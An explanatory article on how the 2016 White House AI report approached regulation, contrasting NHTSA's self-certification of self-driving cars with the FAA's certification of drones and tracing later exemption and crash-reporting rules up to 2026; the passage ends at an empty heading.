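# How the Obama administration's 2016 AI report approached regulation: self-driving cars, drones and risk

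## The 2016 report and the two regulators it used as examples

On 12 October 2016, a hundred days before Barack Obama left office, the White House published its first general report on artificial intelligence, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Most of the report covers the state of the technology, research funding, jobs, fairness, cybersecurity and weapons. Six pages deal with how the government should regulate products that contain AI. The report recommends starting with the rules and agencies that already cover a product, and adapting the rules where AI changes the risk.

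The Council illustrated this with the Department of Transportation (DOT), which houses two safety regulators. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is responsible for road vehicles, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for aircraft and airspace. Both are sector regulators, which oversee one kind of product or activity regardless of the technology it uses. The United States had no regulator with authority over all uses of AI. Shortly before the report, an FAA rule allowing small commercial drones to fly took effect on 29 August 2016, and DOT released a policy on self-driving cars on 20 September.

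### How the report came about, and what force it had

In May 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) chartered the Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence to give technical and policy advice on AI and to follow its development in industry, research and government. The subcommittee was part of the National Science and Technology Council, through which the White House coordinates science policy across federal agencies. The subcommittee's co-chairs were Ed Felten, a deputy US chief technology officer at OSTP, and Michael Garris of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement laboratory. According to Garris's slides, *National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*, the charter ran from 6 May 2016 to 31 July 2017 and the drafting took from May to September. Twenty departments and agencies had seats, including the Central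 Intelligence Agency. NHTSA and the FAA had no seats of their own, but their parent, the Department of Transportation, did.

Outsiders could attend five public workshops that OSTP co-hosted between 24 May and 7 July. The first, in Seattle, covered law and governance, and the last, in New York, covered social and economic effects. More than 2,000 people attended in person. Outsiders could also send written comments in response to OSTP's request for information. In the notice, reproduced in Justia's *Office of Science and Technology Policy June 27, 2016* (2016), OSTP expressed interest in "a view of AI across all sectors". Felten and Lyons (2016) counted 161 responses, from individuals, academics, non-profit organisations and companies, and released them on 6 September. The Council later cited these comments for the view that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be inadvisable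 at that time.

Two other reports came out of the same initiative. The National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), released together with the policy report, set priorities for federally funded research. In December the Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016) examined how automation would affect jobs and wages, and possible policy responses. The advice on regulating AI in products is in the October policy report, which is called "the 2016 report" below.

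The report was not binding. The Council coordinates agencies but has no power to regulate industry, and the report's recommendations are phrased as what agencies "should" do. An agency could ignore them without breaking the law, and a new president could drop them.

The two agencies' documents differed in legal force. DOT's policy on self-driving cars was guidance, which is published advice that isn't legally binding. A carmaker could decline to submit the safety assessment DOT recommended and still sell its cars. The FAA's drone regulation, known as Part 107, was a binding rule. The FAA issued it after publishing a draft and receiving more than 4,600 comments, and a commercial operator who flew outside its limits without permission was breaking the law.

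### Cars: the maker certifies, the regulator checks afterwards

An American carmaker can sell a new model without federal permission. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, the maker itself declares that the vehicle meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), the binding federal rules on vehicle performance and equipment. This process is called self-certification. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016), NHTSA then buys cars from dealerships so that it tests the same vehicles the public gets. It cannot test every model against every standard, so it picks the combinations where a failure would do the most harm.

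A safety standard can be a performance-based rule, which sets the required result and leaves the design open. For example, a braking rule would state the distance within which a car must stop from a given speed, and the manufacturer would choose the brakes. These rules take a long time to write because NHTSA has to find a measure of performance that research supports, set the pass mark, devise a repeatable test, and then take the proposal through public comment. By 2016 it had done this for many mechanical parts but for hardly any self-driving functions.

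The U.S. Department of Transportation (DOT) used the term "highly automated vehicle" for one whose system, rather than its driver, monitors the road (Levels 3 to 5 on SAE International's scale). DOT saw "no specific federal legal barrier" to selling such a vehicle if it had a conventional design and met existing standards. No federal official had to examine the driving software first, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration could not have required this without a new statute giving it authority to approve vehicles in advance. The states still controlled registration, traffic law and insurance, so a car that needed no federal approval might still face conditions in California or Nevada.

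The words "conventional design" are important here. Volpe, DOT's transportation research center, found in a preliminary review that many of the safety standards refer to a driver, defined as the occupant seated "immediately behind the steering control system". A car with a steering wheel and a seat behind it fits that wording even when software drives, but a pod with no steering wheel may not, and its maker may be unable to certify that it meets the standards.

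Such a maker had three ways forward in 2016:

- It could ask NHTSA for a letter of interpretation, explaining how an existing standard applied to the design. This was the quickest route, but a letter could not change what a standard plainly required.
- It could ask for an exemption, a temporary permission to build vehicles that do not meet every standard. On most grounds the limit was 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, with the possibility of renewal.
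- It could petition NHTSA to change the standard itself, which generally took longest.

NHTSA's main power over a self-driving system already on the road was the recall, which requires a manufacturer to notify owners of a safety defect and remedy it. For example, if an automated system regularly failed to brake for cyclists at dusk, NHTSA could find that the defect posed an unreasonable risk to safety and order a recall, even if no safety standard covered that situation. Its mandate extends to emerging risks, so it would not have to wait for a death. But a recall applies to cars that customers already own, so it is a poor substitute for finding the defect before the first sale.

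### Aircraft: no flight without certificates

Aviation law starts from the opposite default. A civil aircraft may not fly unless it has a registration and an airworthiness certificate, and the person flying it needs a pilot's certificate. The airworthiness requirement is a form of pre-market approval, in which the regulator must approve a product before anyone may sell or use it. The U.S. Department of Transportation estimated that this process usually takes three to five years for a new airliner. The Boeing 787, an unusually advanced design, took eight years and an estimated 200,000 hours of FAA staff time.

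Even so, the FAA delegates part of the checking to approved experts whom the manufacturers employ, and it oversees their work. DOT called this "somewhat similar to self-certification", so the two systems differ less in practice than on paper.

None of this was written with drones in mind, but it applied to them. Federal law counts as an aircraft any device that people have made or used for flying, with or without someone on board, and in 2014 the National Transportation Safety Board, which hears appeals against FAA penalties, confirmed that an unmanned aircraft falls under the definition. FAA's *Operation and Certification of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016), the document that contains Part 107, sets out what followed for someone who wanted to photograph roofs for money with a drone weighing a few pounds:

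- The drone had to go through the same airworthiness process as a crewed aircraft.
- The operator needed a commercial pilot's certificate to fly for hire, and that normally took 250 hours of flight time. Much of this training had no bearing on drones, and it left out problems peculiar to them, such as losing the radio link.
- Every pilot had to "see and avoid" other aircraft. The FAA read this as requiring a view from inside the aircraft, so a person standing on the ground could not comply at all.

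Most commercial drone flights were therefore unlawful unless the government made an exception. (Hobbyists flying model aircraft came under a separate provision.) Section 333 of the FAA Modernization and Reform Act of 2012 required the Secretary of Transportation to determine whether some drones could fly safely before the full set of rules was ready, and allowed the Secretary to waive the airworthiness certificate for those that could. DOT granted thousands of exemptions under section 333, but the section did not change the requirement for a pilot's certificate. The need for so many exemptions was a good reason to rewrite the rules, and the FAA did so with Part 107.

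### One piece of advice, two directions

The Council advised both regulators to start from existing law and adapt it. Because existing law differed so much, this called for opposite changes. A self-driving car of ordinary shape was already legal to sell, so adapting the rules meant adding oversight if NHTSA judged that the software brought new risks. For the FAA, it meant removing barriers that made little sense for a machine weighing a few pounds, since commercial drones were illegal to fly without special permission.

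The contrast between the two regulators has exceptions. NHTSA also had barriers to remove, for vehicles without a steering wheel. The FAA added new conditions when it lifted old ones, including a certificate designed for remote pilots.

The drone case also has less to do with AI than the car case. Part 107 covers aircraft that a person flies from the ground, and some of those contain little that anyone would call AI. The National Science and Technology Council reserved the word "autonomous" for aircraft under the control of a machine. By October 2016, the FAA had shown how to fit a new kind of aircraft into old law, but the Council acknowledged that the agency had not yet announced a clear path to rules for fully autonomous flight.

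Of the report's 23 recommendations, five belong to the section on regulation.

| No. | Addressed to | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | All agencies | Bring in technical experts at senior level when setting regulatory policy for products that use AI |
| 6 | All agencies | Use staff assignments and exchanges to widen the workforce's knowledge of current technology |
| 7 | DOT | Work with industry and researchers to share more data for safety, research and other purposes |
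| 8 | US government | Invest in an automated air traffic management system that can handle autonomous and piloted aircraft alike |
| 9 | DOT | Keep developing an evolving framework of regulation for the safe integration of fully automated vehicles and drones, including novel vehicle designs |

None of the five sets a deadline, proposes a new agency or asks Congress for new powers. Recommendations 5 and 6 are about agency staff. They matter more under this approach than they would under a general AI regulator, because every agency needs people who understand the AI in its own sector well enough to judge it. The Council pointed to an existing program through which federal agencies lend employees to universities and state governments and borrow theirs.

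Recommendation 7 responds to a difference between the two industries. Commercial aviation already had ways to share data on incidents short of disaster, although the National Science and Technology Council doubted that newly certified drone operators would be in the habit of reporting them. The car industry had nothing comparable. According to the Council, only fatal road accidents were reported consistently, while states and localities collected data on other accidents in different ways or not at all. Without records of minor crashes and near misses, a company has to drive many more miles to show that its system is safe.

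Recommendation 9 is the closest the report comes to instructing the two regulators, but it doesn't specify whether they should add or remove requirements. NHTSA could follow it by writing a new requirement, and the FAA could follow it by lifting an old one.

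## Adapting existing regulation according to the risk AI adds or removes

The advice to NHTSA and the FAA rests on one paragraph of reasoning. In it, the National Science and Technology Council set out how to approach the regulation of a product that contains AI:

1. Weigh the risks that the AI may reduce against those it may increase.
2. If existing regulations cover a risk, start by asking whether they already deal with it adequately or need adapting.
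3. If the regulatory response would raise compliance costs or slow useful innovation, consider how to lower those costs without harming safety or market fairness.

Suppose a carmaker adds software that brakes automatically for obstacles. The software will prevent some collisions that a distracted driver would have caused, but it may cause a few others by braking hard for a shadow. NHTSA already regulates the car, so it would next check whether its existing rules suffice. A standard that measures how far a car travels once the brakes engage doesn't test whether software engages them at the right moment, so NHTSA would have to adapt it. To keep costs down, the agency might choose a track test with dummy pedestrians over an inspection of the source code, if the test caught the same faults.

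The Council did not say how favourable the balance of risks has to be. It put the American road death rate at about one per 100 million vehicle miles, or ten per billion. Suppose software prevented six of those ten deaths and caused three of a new kind. Seven people would die instead of ten. A regulator who counted only deaths would approve the software, but another might reasonably hesitate if all three were cyclists whom a human driver would have seen.

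The balance is also hard to measure. Deaths are so rare per mile that a self-driving fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death before its record alone showed, with 95 percent confidence, that it was no deadlier than ordinary traffic. Regulators will usually have to decide long before that, using evidence from simulations, test tracks and minor crashes.

The second step has a larger gap. It applies only to risks that existing regulations cover, and the Council gave no instruction for other risks.

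### Three meanings of "risk-based"

People often describe this kind of regulation as "risk-based", but the term can refer to quite different practices:

- **Comparing risks.** The regulator asks whether adding AI makes a product safer or more dangerous overall, as in the Council's first step.
- **Permitting low-risk uses first.** The regulator opens the market to the safest uses and relaxes the limits as evidence accumulates, as the FAA did with small drones.
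- **Targeting inspections.** The regulator spends its limited testing budget where a failure would do the most harm, as NHTSA does when it picks vehicles to test.

An agency can do any one of these without the others. For example, NHTSA could target its inspections well without asking whether driving software saves lives on balance. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sorts uses of AI into risk classes and attaches duties to each class, whereas the Council left the judgement of risk to each agency.

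### What the public comments supported

The Council supported its approach by citing the public's responses to OSTP's request for information. It reported a "general consensus" among commenters against broad regulation, and said that they wanted agencies to adapt existing regulation as necessary. For example, they thought vehicle safety regulation could accommodate self-driving cars without a change of structure.

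This claim is narrower than it may appear, because the Council did not discuss creating a general AI regulator, either in its pages on regulation or in its later pages on fairness and safety. Someone could have opposed broad regulation in 2016 and still wanted a new agency to advise other regulators or deal with a few dangerous uses.

The evidence for the consensus is also thin. The Council's footnote refers to the post by Felten and Lyons, which counts the responses but does not describe what respondents thought about regulation. A simple count would mislead anyway. In OSTP's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the published collection of responses, one student's comment appears twice, word for word, one person's answers to three questions count as three responses, and another response is a joke about welcoming our artificial overlords. Respondents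 could also choose which questions to answer, so silence about regulation did not mean agreement. Some were more interested in public opinion. Joshua New of the Center for Data Innovation, which had sent in a response, told FedScoop that the most important thing government could do was to destigmatise AI.

Several responses do fit the Council's description. A group writing about startups asked for a "light-touch" approach. Mark MacCarthy of the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade body, wanted governments to regulate outcomes rather than the technology that produced them. Hagemann (2016), in *Public Interest Comment*, written for the libertarian Niskanen Center, went further than the Council, arguing that regulators "should stand down for the time being" and intervene only when the prospect of harm became realistic enough to justify it. The Council's approach gave regulators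 more to do because they would have to examine their rules before anyone had demonstrated harm.

Other respondents wanted new rules. Chris Nicholson of Skymind, an AI company, thought government should require transparency for every algorithm that filters or interprets data for courts and police. One member of the public asked for legislation to put AI technology in the public domain. Thierer, Castillo O'Sullivan and Russell (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, found that "many" of the comments called for precautionary intervention, and that the most critical ones worried more about discrimination and inequality than about lost jobs. They wrote for the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, and opposed such intervention, so they had some reason to overstate the demand for it. But they cited specific comments, including those from the Center for Democracy and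 Technology and the philosopher Shannon Vallor.

Both accounts can be true. Nicholson's proposal covers two uses of AI, and he could have made it while opposing a general law on AI research. The Council's claim is plausible if it means that few respondents wanted one broad law. It is much weaker evidence that they thought existing law was enough for courts, policing or hiring.

### Harms inside and outside the existing sectors

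The Council's approach works best where a harm falls within a sector that already has a regulator. The braking software clearly meets this condition because it is part of a car, the likely harm is a crash, and NHTSA has authority over both.

This approach fits sentencing scores less well, because no counterpart of NHTSA sets standards for the tools that produce them or recalls defective ones. Some American judges were using commercial software that estimated a defendant's risk of offending again, and prison officials used similar scores in parole decisions. The National Science and Technology Council discussed evidence from the news organisation ProPublica that one such tool produced racially biased scores.

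The Council made two recommendations about AI used for important decisions about individuals, both outside its section on regulation. In Recommendation 16, it asks federal agencies that use such systems to take extra care to verify that the systems are effective and fair. In Recommendation 17, it asks agencies that fund such systems through grants to state and local governments to review the terms of the grants. Neither recommendation covers a scoring tool that a county buys with its own money.

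One reply is that some existing laws already apply across many sectors. In his response in the OSTP collection, MacCarthy pointed to discrimination law, under which a court or agency can ask whether a statistical method puts a protected group at a disadvantage, whether it serves a legitimate business need, and whether some alternative would meet that need with less harm. He applied this test to the use of credit data to price car insurance, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an agency that protects consumers across most of the economy, had studied in 2007. Protected groups had lower scores and paid more, but the scores did predict insurance risk, they were not just a proxy for race, and the FTC found no equally accurate model that did less harm. MacCarthy concluded that the scores would probably pass.

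His example shows that old laws that don't mention AI can still be used to assess a new statistical method. But he acknowledged that these protections apply only in certain fields, and he listed lending, insurance, housing and employment but not criminal sentencing. Even Thierer and colleagues, who opposed most early regulation, thought more public oversight might be appropriate for sentencing and policing software. They saw it as an extension of the transparency people expect from any government contractor.

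A general-purpose model is even harder to assign to a regulator, because people can use the same system for many unrelated tasks, such as drafting a contract, writing software or answering a medical question. In 2016 the Council could largely set this problem aside. It observed that each application of AI seemed to need its own methods, and it agreed with the prevailing expert view that AI as capable as a person across the full range of tasks was at least decades away. If every system has one job, it makes sense to assign each one to the regulator for that field, such as a driving system to the car regulator.

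The Council considered the possibility of machines that far exceed human intelligence and concluded that it should have little influence on current policy. It reasoned that the government should do almost the same things in the near term whether or not the fears were justified: deal with present security, privacy and safety risks, and fund research on longer-term ones. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, was pleased that the subject was addressed at all. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) describes the result as "very promising" and quotes the recommendation to invest in research on longer-term capabilities.

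The general-purpose models developed since then expose a weakness in dividing regulation by sector. A medical regulator can test a diagnostic tool built on such a model, and a financial regulator can test a lending tool built on the same one. Neither is responsible for the model itself, or for someone who uses it at home to write malicious software. Sector regulators can still usefully oversee the uses they understand, but someone else has to examine the risks those uses share.

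### The expertise argument

Even where a sector regulator clearly has authority, it may not understand the technology. The Council illustrated this with an example from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, in which a company trains a model to detect false names among its users. The model learns that, across the whole population, a first name that appears only once in the data is more likely to be invented. But members of a small ethnic minority with distinctive names will also have first names that appear only once, so the model will wrongly reject them more often.

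Nobody in this example is prejudiced, and the data represent the population accurately, so a regulator who looked only for biased programmers or a skewed dataset would find nothing wrong. Finding the fault requires comparing error rates between groups, which a high overall accuracy score would make seem unnecessary.

This is the reason for Recommendations 5 and 6, on expert staff. The National Science and Technology Council wanted these experts involved at every stage of regulation. If an agency consults engineers only after drafting a rule, they may find that nobody can carry out the test the rule requires.

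It is less clear that every agency could find such people. The Council noted that the National Institutes of Health had a research and development budget of more than $30 billion, while the Department of Labor had $14 million. These budgets were for research, not regulation, but they suggest how unevenly the government had spread its technical capacity. The staff exchanges in Recommendation 6 can bring in current knowledge quickly, but people on temporary assignments leave, and the Council expected the private sector to be the main source of progress in AI.

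### The case for and against a general AI regulator

One answer to both problems is to put the scarce experts in a single agency and give it authority over risks that no sector covers. Several legal scholars had proposed something similar. Ryan Calo suggested a Federal Robotics Commission in 2014. In 2016 Matthew Scherer proposed an Artificial Intelligence Development Act and an agency to certify AI systems. He would have used tort law, under which injured people claim compensation, to create incentives, by limiting the liability of certified systems' makers and holding uncertified systems to a stricter standard. Andrew Tutt's "An FDA for Algorithms" proposed an agency modeled on the federal regulator of food and drugs.

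Thierer and colleagues classed these proposals as precautionary, and described them as requiring innovators to submit their technology for review or, at a minimum, creating a body to advise other officials. An advisory commission could lend engineers to both NHTSA and a medical regulator without taking any decision away from either, whereas a licensing agency could stop a product from reaching the market. Scherer's scheme falls between them, because a company could decline certification and accept the greater legal risk.

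One practical objection to an agency with binding powers is that someone has to define AI. The Council noted that experts had no agreed definition and that people often stop calling a technique AI once it becomes routine. A statute covering "artificial intelligence" in general might apply to both spam filters and driving software. Thierer and colleagues warned that rules written for one kind of application could hold back another. These concerns are a good argument against uniform rules for all AI, but not against an agency whose statute lists the uses or capabilities it covers.

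They also feared that companies or other interests would capture a new agency and use its power for their own ends. That can happen to a sector regulator too, but overlap with existing regulators is a problem more specific to a new agency. If an AI agency approved a car's driving software and NHTSA later found it defective, the two agencies would have to decide whose judgement prevailed, and the AI agency would still need people who understood braking and traffic.

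A middle course was to give more authority to an agency that already worked across sectors. The law professor Danielle Keats Citron wanted the FTC to be able to audit companies' algorithms. Thierer and colleagues objected that this would add another opaque authority, and that reading the code of a system that learns from data may reveal little about how it behaves. The second objection is weaker against tests of the system's outputs, which can reveal unequal error rates even when nobody can explain the code.

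### The cost of waiting

The Council's commenters opposed broad regulation "at this time", a position that depends on the government losing little by waiting. Hagemann argued that early rules based on hypothetical harms would hinder progress and discourage private investment. Thierer and colleagues added that regulators often misjudge which new things are dangerous, and that people discover many safety improvements only by trial and error. They pointed to the internet, which the Clinton administration had largely left to the private sector in the 1990s.

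They also cited an estimate of what delay could cost on the roads. It projected how many more people would die if regulation slowed the deployment of driverless cars:

| Slowdown in deployment | Additional deaths | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 15,500 | 31 years |
| 10 percent | 34,600 | 33 years |
| 25 percent | 112,400 | 40 years |

The figures work out to between 500 and about 2,800 deaths a year, which is a good reason to include the harm of delay in the Council's first step. But the calculation assumes that driverless cars are safer than human drivers. If early versions were more dangerous, slowing their deployment would save lives until the software improved. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that good rules speed up adoption. Experts at the government's workshops said that worries about safety and control were among the main obstacles to using AI in the real world,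 so a credible test might help a safe product reach the market sooner.

How long a regulator can wait depends on whether it can correct mistakes afterwards. A search company can fix a bad result within hours, but a defendant who spends an extra year in prison because of a faulty score can't get the year back, and may never learn that the score was wrong. Thierer and colleagues allowed for more regulation where a threat was highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. If a harm must meet all five conditions, the test is too demanding for most products. A braking fault that killed five people a year would not be catastrophic in any ordinary sense, yet NHTSA would certainly want to act.

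They also drew on Scherer's own account of why regulating AI in advance is difficult. Small, scattered teams can develop it with little visible infrastructure, and outsiders may be unable to detect its dangerous features. These difficulties also make waiting riskier, because a regulator who cannot see a defect before release may not recognise it afterwards either.

### The question in 2025

In 2025 the White House again asked the public about AI and existing regulation. This time OSTP sought examples of federal rules and procedures that "unnecessarily hinder" the development or use of AI, and took comments from 26 September to 27 October, according to a submission published by the Mercatus Center (2025). The International Center for Law & Economics listed the five kinds of barrier in the request: regulatory mismatch, structural incompatibility, lack of regulatory clarity, direct hindrance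 and organisational factors. A vehicle standard that assumes a human driver would be an obvious example of such a barrier.

Like the Council in 2016, OSTP started from agencies' existing rules. But the Council had first asked what risks AI added or removed, and then how to reduce the cost of regulating them, whereas OSTP began its 2025 request with the cost. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) rejected that starting point and argued that existing laws were necessary to protect the people AI affects. It also pointed out that OSTP had acknowledged in its notice that suitable policy could both support innovation and safeguard the public interest.

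## Self-driving cars: voluntary guidance or approval before sale

The Federal Automated Vehicles Policy, published three weeks before the 2016 report, has four parts: a safety assessment for companies to complete voluntarily, a model for dividing the work between federal and state governments, a guide to NHTSA's existing powers, and a discussion of powers NHTSA might want later.

The U.S. Department of Transportation chose guidance over binding rules because guidance was faster. NHTSA could publish it at once, take comments afterwards and revise it about once a year, but companies had no duty to comply.

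### The fifteen-point assessment

DOT asked every company testing or selling a highly automated vehicle to send NHTSA a letter covering fifteen areas. Much of the assessment depends on the "operational design domain", which is the conditions in which the system is meant to drive: the types of road, places, speeds, weather and time of day. An airport shuttle's domain might be six named streets, below 25 miles per hour, in dry daylight. Its maker would have to show that the shuttle stayed within those limits, but not that it could merge onto a motorway in snow.

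Another area, fallback, covers what the car does when a part fails or conditions fall outside the domain. The car has to reach a "minimal risk condition", for example by stopping out of the way of traffic. If the design relies on a person to take over, DOT wanted the maker to allow for a driver who was drowsy, drunk or not paying attention.

Validation is the testing that supports these promises, in simulation, on tracks and on public roads. DOT suggested testing more than two dozen skills, such as merging at high speed and obeying a police officer who overrides a traffic light. It adapted the list from a Californian research programme, whose researchers considered these skills necessary but "by no means sufficient" for public roads.

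The other twelve areas were:

- detecting and responding to objects and events
- recording and sharing data
- privacy
- safe system design
- cybersecurity
- communication with people inside and outside the car
- protection in a crash
- training for owners and staff
- registration and certification
- behaviour after a crash
- compliance with traffic law
- ethical choices, such as how to weigh an occupant's safety against a stranger's

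Companies had to provide little in the letter. For each area, the company would tick a box to show that it met the guidance, did not meet it, or considered it inapplicable, and an authorised official would sign beside each answer. The company would submit evidence only if NHTSA asked for more. It could tick "does not meet" for all fifteen areas and still sell the car, provided the car met the existing safety standards.

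Making the letter voluntary is a serious weakness, because a careful company will send a thorough one and a careless company may send nothing. NHTSA therefore learns least about the companies it has most reason to worry about. DOT seems to have seen the problem, because it listed a rule making the letter compulsory among its next steps. The best defence of starting with a voluntary letter is that nobody yet knew which questions mattered most, and a binding rule would have been slow to correct. NHTSA could still order a recall whether or not a company had sent a letter.

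### States, and the limits of guidance

In its model policy for states, DOT kept the existing division of powers and made NHTSA responsible for driving software. States would continue to decide liability and license human drivers. A state that wanted to oversee road tests could require an application, a trained, licensed test driver and at least $5 million of insurance. DOT also suggested that states treat the automated system as the "driver" when applying their traffic laws.

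DOT strongly encouraged states to leave the technology's performance to federal regulators, but could not require them to. Federal law overrides a state's vehicle standard only where a federal standard covers the same aspect of performance, and no federal standard covered how well software drives. Because DOT chose guidance, states could still adopt fifty different sets of requirements, which DOT had hoped to prevent.

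The third part of the policy explained how to use interpretations, exemptions, rulemaking petitions and NHTSA's recall power, without changing any of them. NHTSA had often taken years to answer such requests. It now promised to answer simple requests for interpretation within 60 days, and aimed to decide simple exemption requests within six months and complex ones within twelve.

### The case for and against approval before sale

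In the last and most far-reaching part of the policy, DOT discussed a power to order an immediate halt to an imminent hazard, new tools for checking software updates after sale, and tests that vary from one run to the next so that a manufacturer could not program a car to pass a fixed course. The most radical option was pre-market approval, which would require NHTSA to find a highly automated vehicle safe before anyone could sell it. DOT asked for comments on the idea without endorsing or rejecting it.

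Its main argument for approval before sale was that people might be more willing to ride in a driverless car if the government had examined and approved it. There was also a precedent inside the department, where the FAA already approved complex, software-driven products such as airliner autopilots.

The arguments against approval before sale were mostly practical. NHTSA would have had no agreed measure of good driving and no test to apply, so it would have had to rely on "engineering judgment", and carmakers could not have predicted its decisions. Carmakers bring out new models every year, and a long review could delay production. Replacing self-certification entirely would also have required a large increase in NHTSA's resources.

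The FAA cautioned NHTSA about the comparison. The FAA deals with a few manufacturers and rarely has to approve an entirely new airliner. Its review of the Boeing 787 took eight years and 200,000 hours, which is 100 years of one person's work at 2,000 hours a year. If twenty new car models a year each needed a tenth as much, NHTSA would need 200 people for the reviews alone.

That calculation probably overstates the burden. The FAA had to examine the whole aircraft. If a carmaker put the same driving system into several models, NHTSA could examine the system once and then check how it worked in each model.

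The lack of tests is a harder objection, but it applies to self-certification too, because if NHTSA can't measure how well a car drives, the maker's certificate doesn't cover it either. The choice between the two systems determines who bears the consequences of that uncertainty. Approval makes manufacturers wait, and people may die in ordinary crashes that the new cars would have prevented, while self-certification lets cars that no regulator has examined onto public roads.

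DOT also described a hybrid. The manufacturer would certify everything that a federal standard already covered, such as the brakes, and NHTSA or a supervised outside expert would approve only the features that no standard covered. As NHTSA wrote new standards, those features would move to self-certification. DOT already ran a mixed system for hazardous materials, in which shippers certify most cargoes themselves but explosives need approval. The hybrid would greatly reduce the workload, but approvals would still require judgement because they would cover only the features for which NHTSA had no tests. Like full approval, the hybrid would have required a new statute.

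### How many miles are enough?

Any approval scheme has to settle what evidence is sufficient. The threshold of 300 million miles without a death follows from the ordinary American rate of about one death per 100 million miles. If a self-driving fleet were exactly that dangerous, its chance of driving *n* million miles without a death would be e^(−*n*/100), or about 5 percent at 300 million miles. A more dangerous fleet would have a smaller chance, so reaching 300 million miles without a death gives 95 percent confidence that a fleet is safer than ordinary traffic. In general, the number of death-free miles needed for this confidence is about 3 divided by the death rate per mile.

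Even a fleet with half the death rate of ordinary traffic would have only a 22 percent chance of passing the test by driving 300 million miles without a death. One death raises the requirement to about 474 million miles, and a second to about 630 million.

A company whose cars have no steering wheel would struggle to drive that far, because an exemption normally covers only 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. Much depends on how hard the vehicles work:

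| Assumption | First year | Second year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 miles per vehicle a year, each batch on the road from the start of its year | 100 million | 200 million | 300 million |
| 40,000 miles per vehicle a year, vehicles arriving evenly through each year | 50 million | 150 million | 200 million |
| 12,000 miles per vehicle a year, each batch on the road from the start of its year | 30 million | 60 million | 90 million |

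Even on the most generous of these assumptions, the company reaches the threshold on the last day of the exemption, and only if nobody has died. Manufacturers had told DOT that the limits gave them little reason to apply, because so few vehicles could not produce enough data. DOT suggested that Congress might allow 5,000 vehicles a year for five years. At 40,000 miles each, such a fleet would pass 300 million miles after about fifteen months. (A robotaxi with a steering wheel that meets existing standards needs no exemption, so its maker can run as many as state law allows.)

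Software updates complicate the mileage count. If a company changes its driving software every month, the total includes miles driven by different versions of the system. A regulator has to decide how much of the old record still applies, and the formula does not cover that decision.

The data sharing that the National Science and Technology Council sought in Recommendation 7 could shorten the wait. If human drivers had a certain kind of minor collision once every million miles, three million miles without one would be enough to show, with the same confidence, that a fleet was no worse in that respect. DOT wanted companies to record near misses as well as crashes, and to share the data after removing anything that identified the owner or user. Every company could then test its cars on an unusual situation that only one company's car had met.

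One company's safe miles are weak evidence that another company's software is safe. Minor collisions are also an imperfect guide to fatal ones, since a car could reliably avoid bumps in car parks and still fail to detect a pedestrian on an unlit road.

### Compulsory crash reports

DOT replaced the 2016 guidance in 2017 with another voluntary version, which NHTSA did not begin to update until 2026. In 2021, NHTSA used its enforcement powers to impose the first important duty specific to automated driving. Its standing general order requires named companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, or Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while a human watches the road. Until then, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), the agency had heard about such crashes haphazardly, from the media, the police or companies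 that chose to report them.

NHTSA narrowed the order in April 2025, and the changes took effect in June. Companies no longer had to report some kinds of crash that had seldom led to follow-up, and several companies no longer had to report the same crash. Most crashes that were reportable before the change remained so, but it is harder to compare figures from before and after it.

From June to the end of 2025, companies reported 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving Level 2 systems. The data do not include the miles each kind of vehicle drove, so the lower count for automated driving systems does not show that they are safer. A report also does not mean that the automated system was at fault.

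To compare robotaxis with human drivers, a researcher would need the companies' mileage and a human crash rate for the same streets and the same severity of crash. Human drivers often don't report a scraped bumper, but a robotaxi company may have to, so a simple count would make robotaxis look worse than they are. A robotaxi that stays off difficult roads would look better than it should when compared with the national average. Crashes that cause injuries or set off airbags allow a fairer comparison than scrapes, and they accumulate much faster than deaths.

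The reports have been more useful for finding particular defects. NHTSA says its contact with companies under the revised order helped it open seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls between June 2025 and July 2026. The 2016 policy also relied on enforcement after sale, but NHTSA now has much better information for it.

### Exemptions as a form of approval

In April 2025 DOT announced a new framework for automated vehicles. Its stated principles were to prioritise the safety of vehicles already on public roads, remove unnecessary regulatory barriers and enable commercial deployment. NHTSA had previously given research and demonstration exemptions only to imported vehicles, and it now opened them to vehicles built in the United States.

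In June 2025 NHTSA also changed how it handles the commercial exemptions with the 2,500-vehicle limit. It had rarely attached conditions to these exemptions, and when it did, the conditions stayed fixed for the life of the vehicles. It can now also issue an "operational authorization" suited to what the system can do at the time. A company might begin with slow driving in one district and later ask to go faster or farther.

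Zoox, whose robotaxis have no steering wheel, received a commercial exemption on 30 July 2026. NHTSA announced the decision in *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. The exemption allows Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, under oversight that NHTSA can adjust as the technology develops.

For a vehicle like this, the exemption process is close to the pre-market approval that DOT discussed in 2016. NHTSA has to publish the application, invite comments, and find that the exemption is in the public interest and fits one of four grounds in the statute, such as the vehicle being at least as safe overall as one that meets the standards. Yet a robotaxi with a steering wheel can carry passengers without this federal review, even if its software is worse. The level of scrutiny depends on the controls in the cabin,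 which are a poor guide to how well the car drives.

This scrutiny may also be temporary. In 2026 NHTSA proposed changing several standards that assume a human driver. For example, vehicles without manual controls would no longer need a gear display or windscreen wipers, and brake tests would no longer depend on a pedal. These are sensible adaptations of the kind the Council recommended. But NHTSA expects that individual exemptions may become unnecessary once it has finished changing the standards. If so, the review that comes with an exemption would also end.

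### The first performance standards

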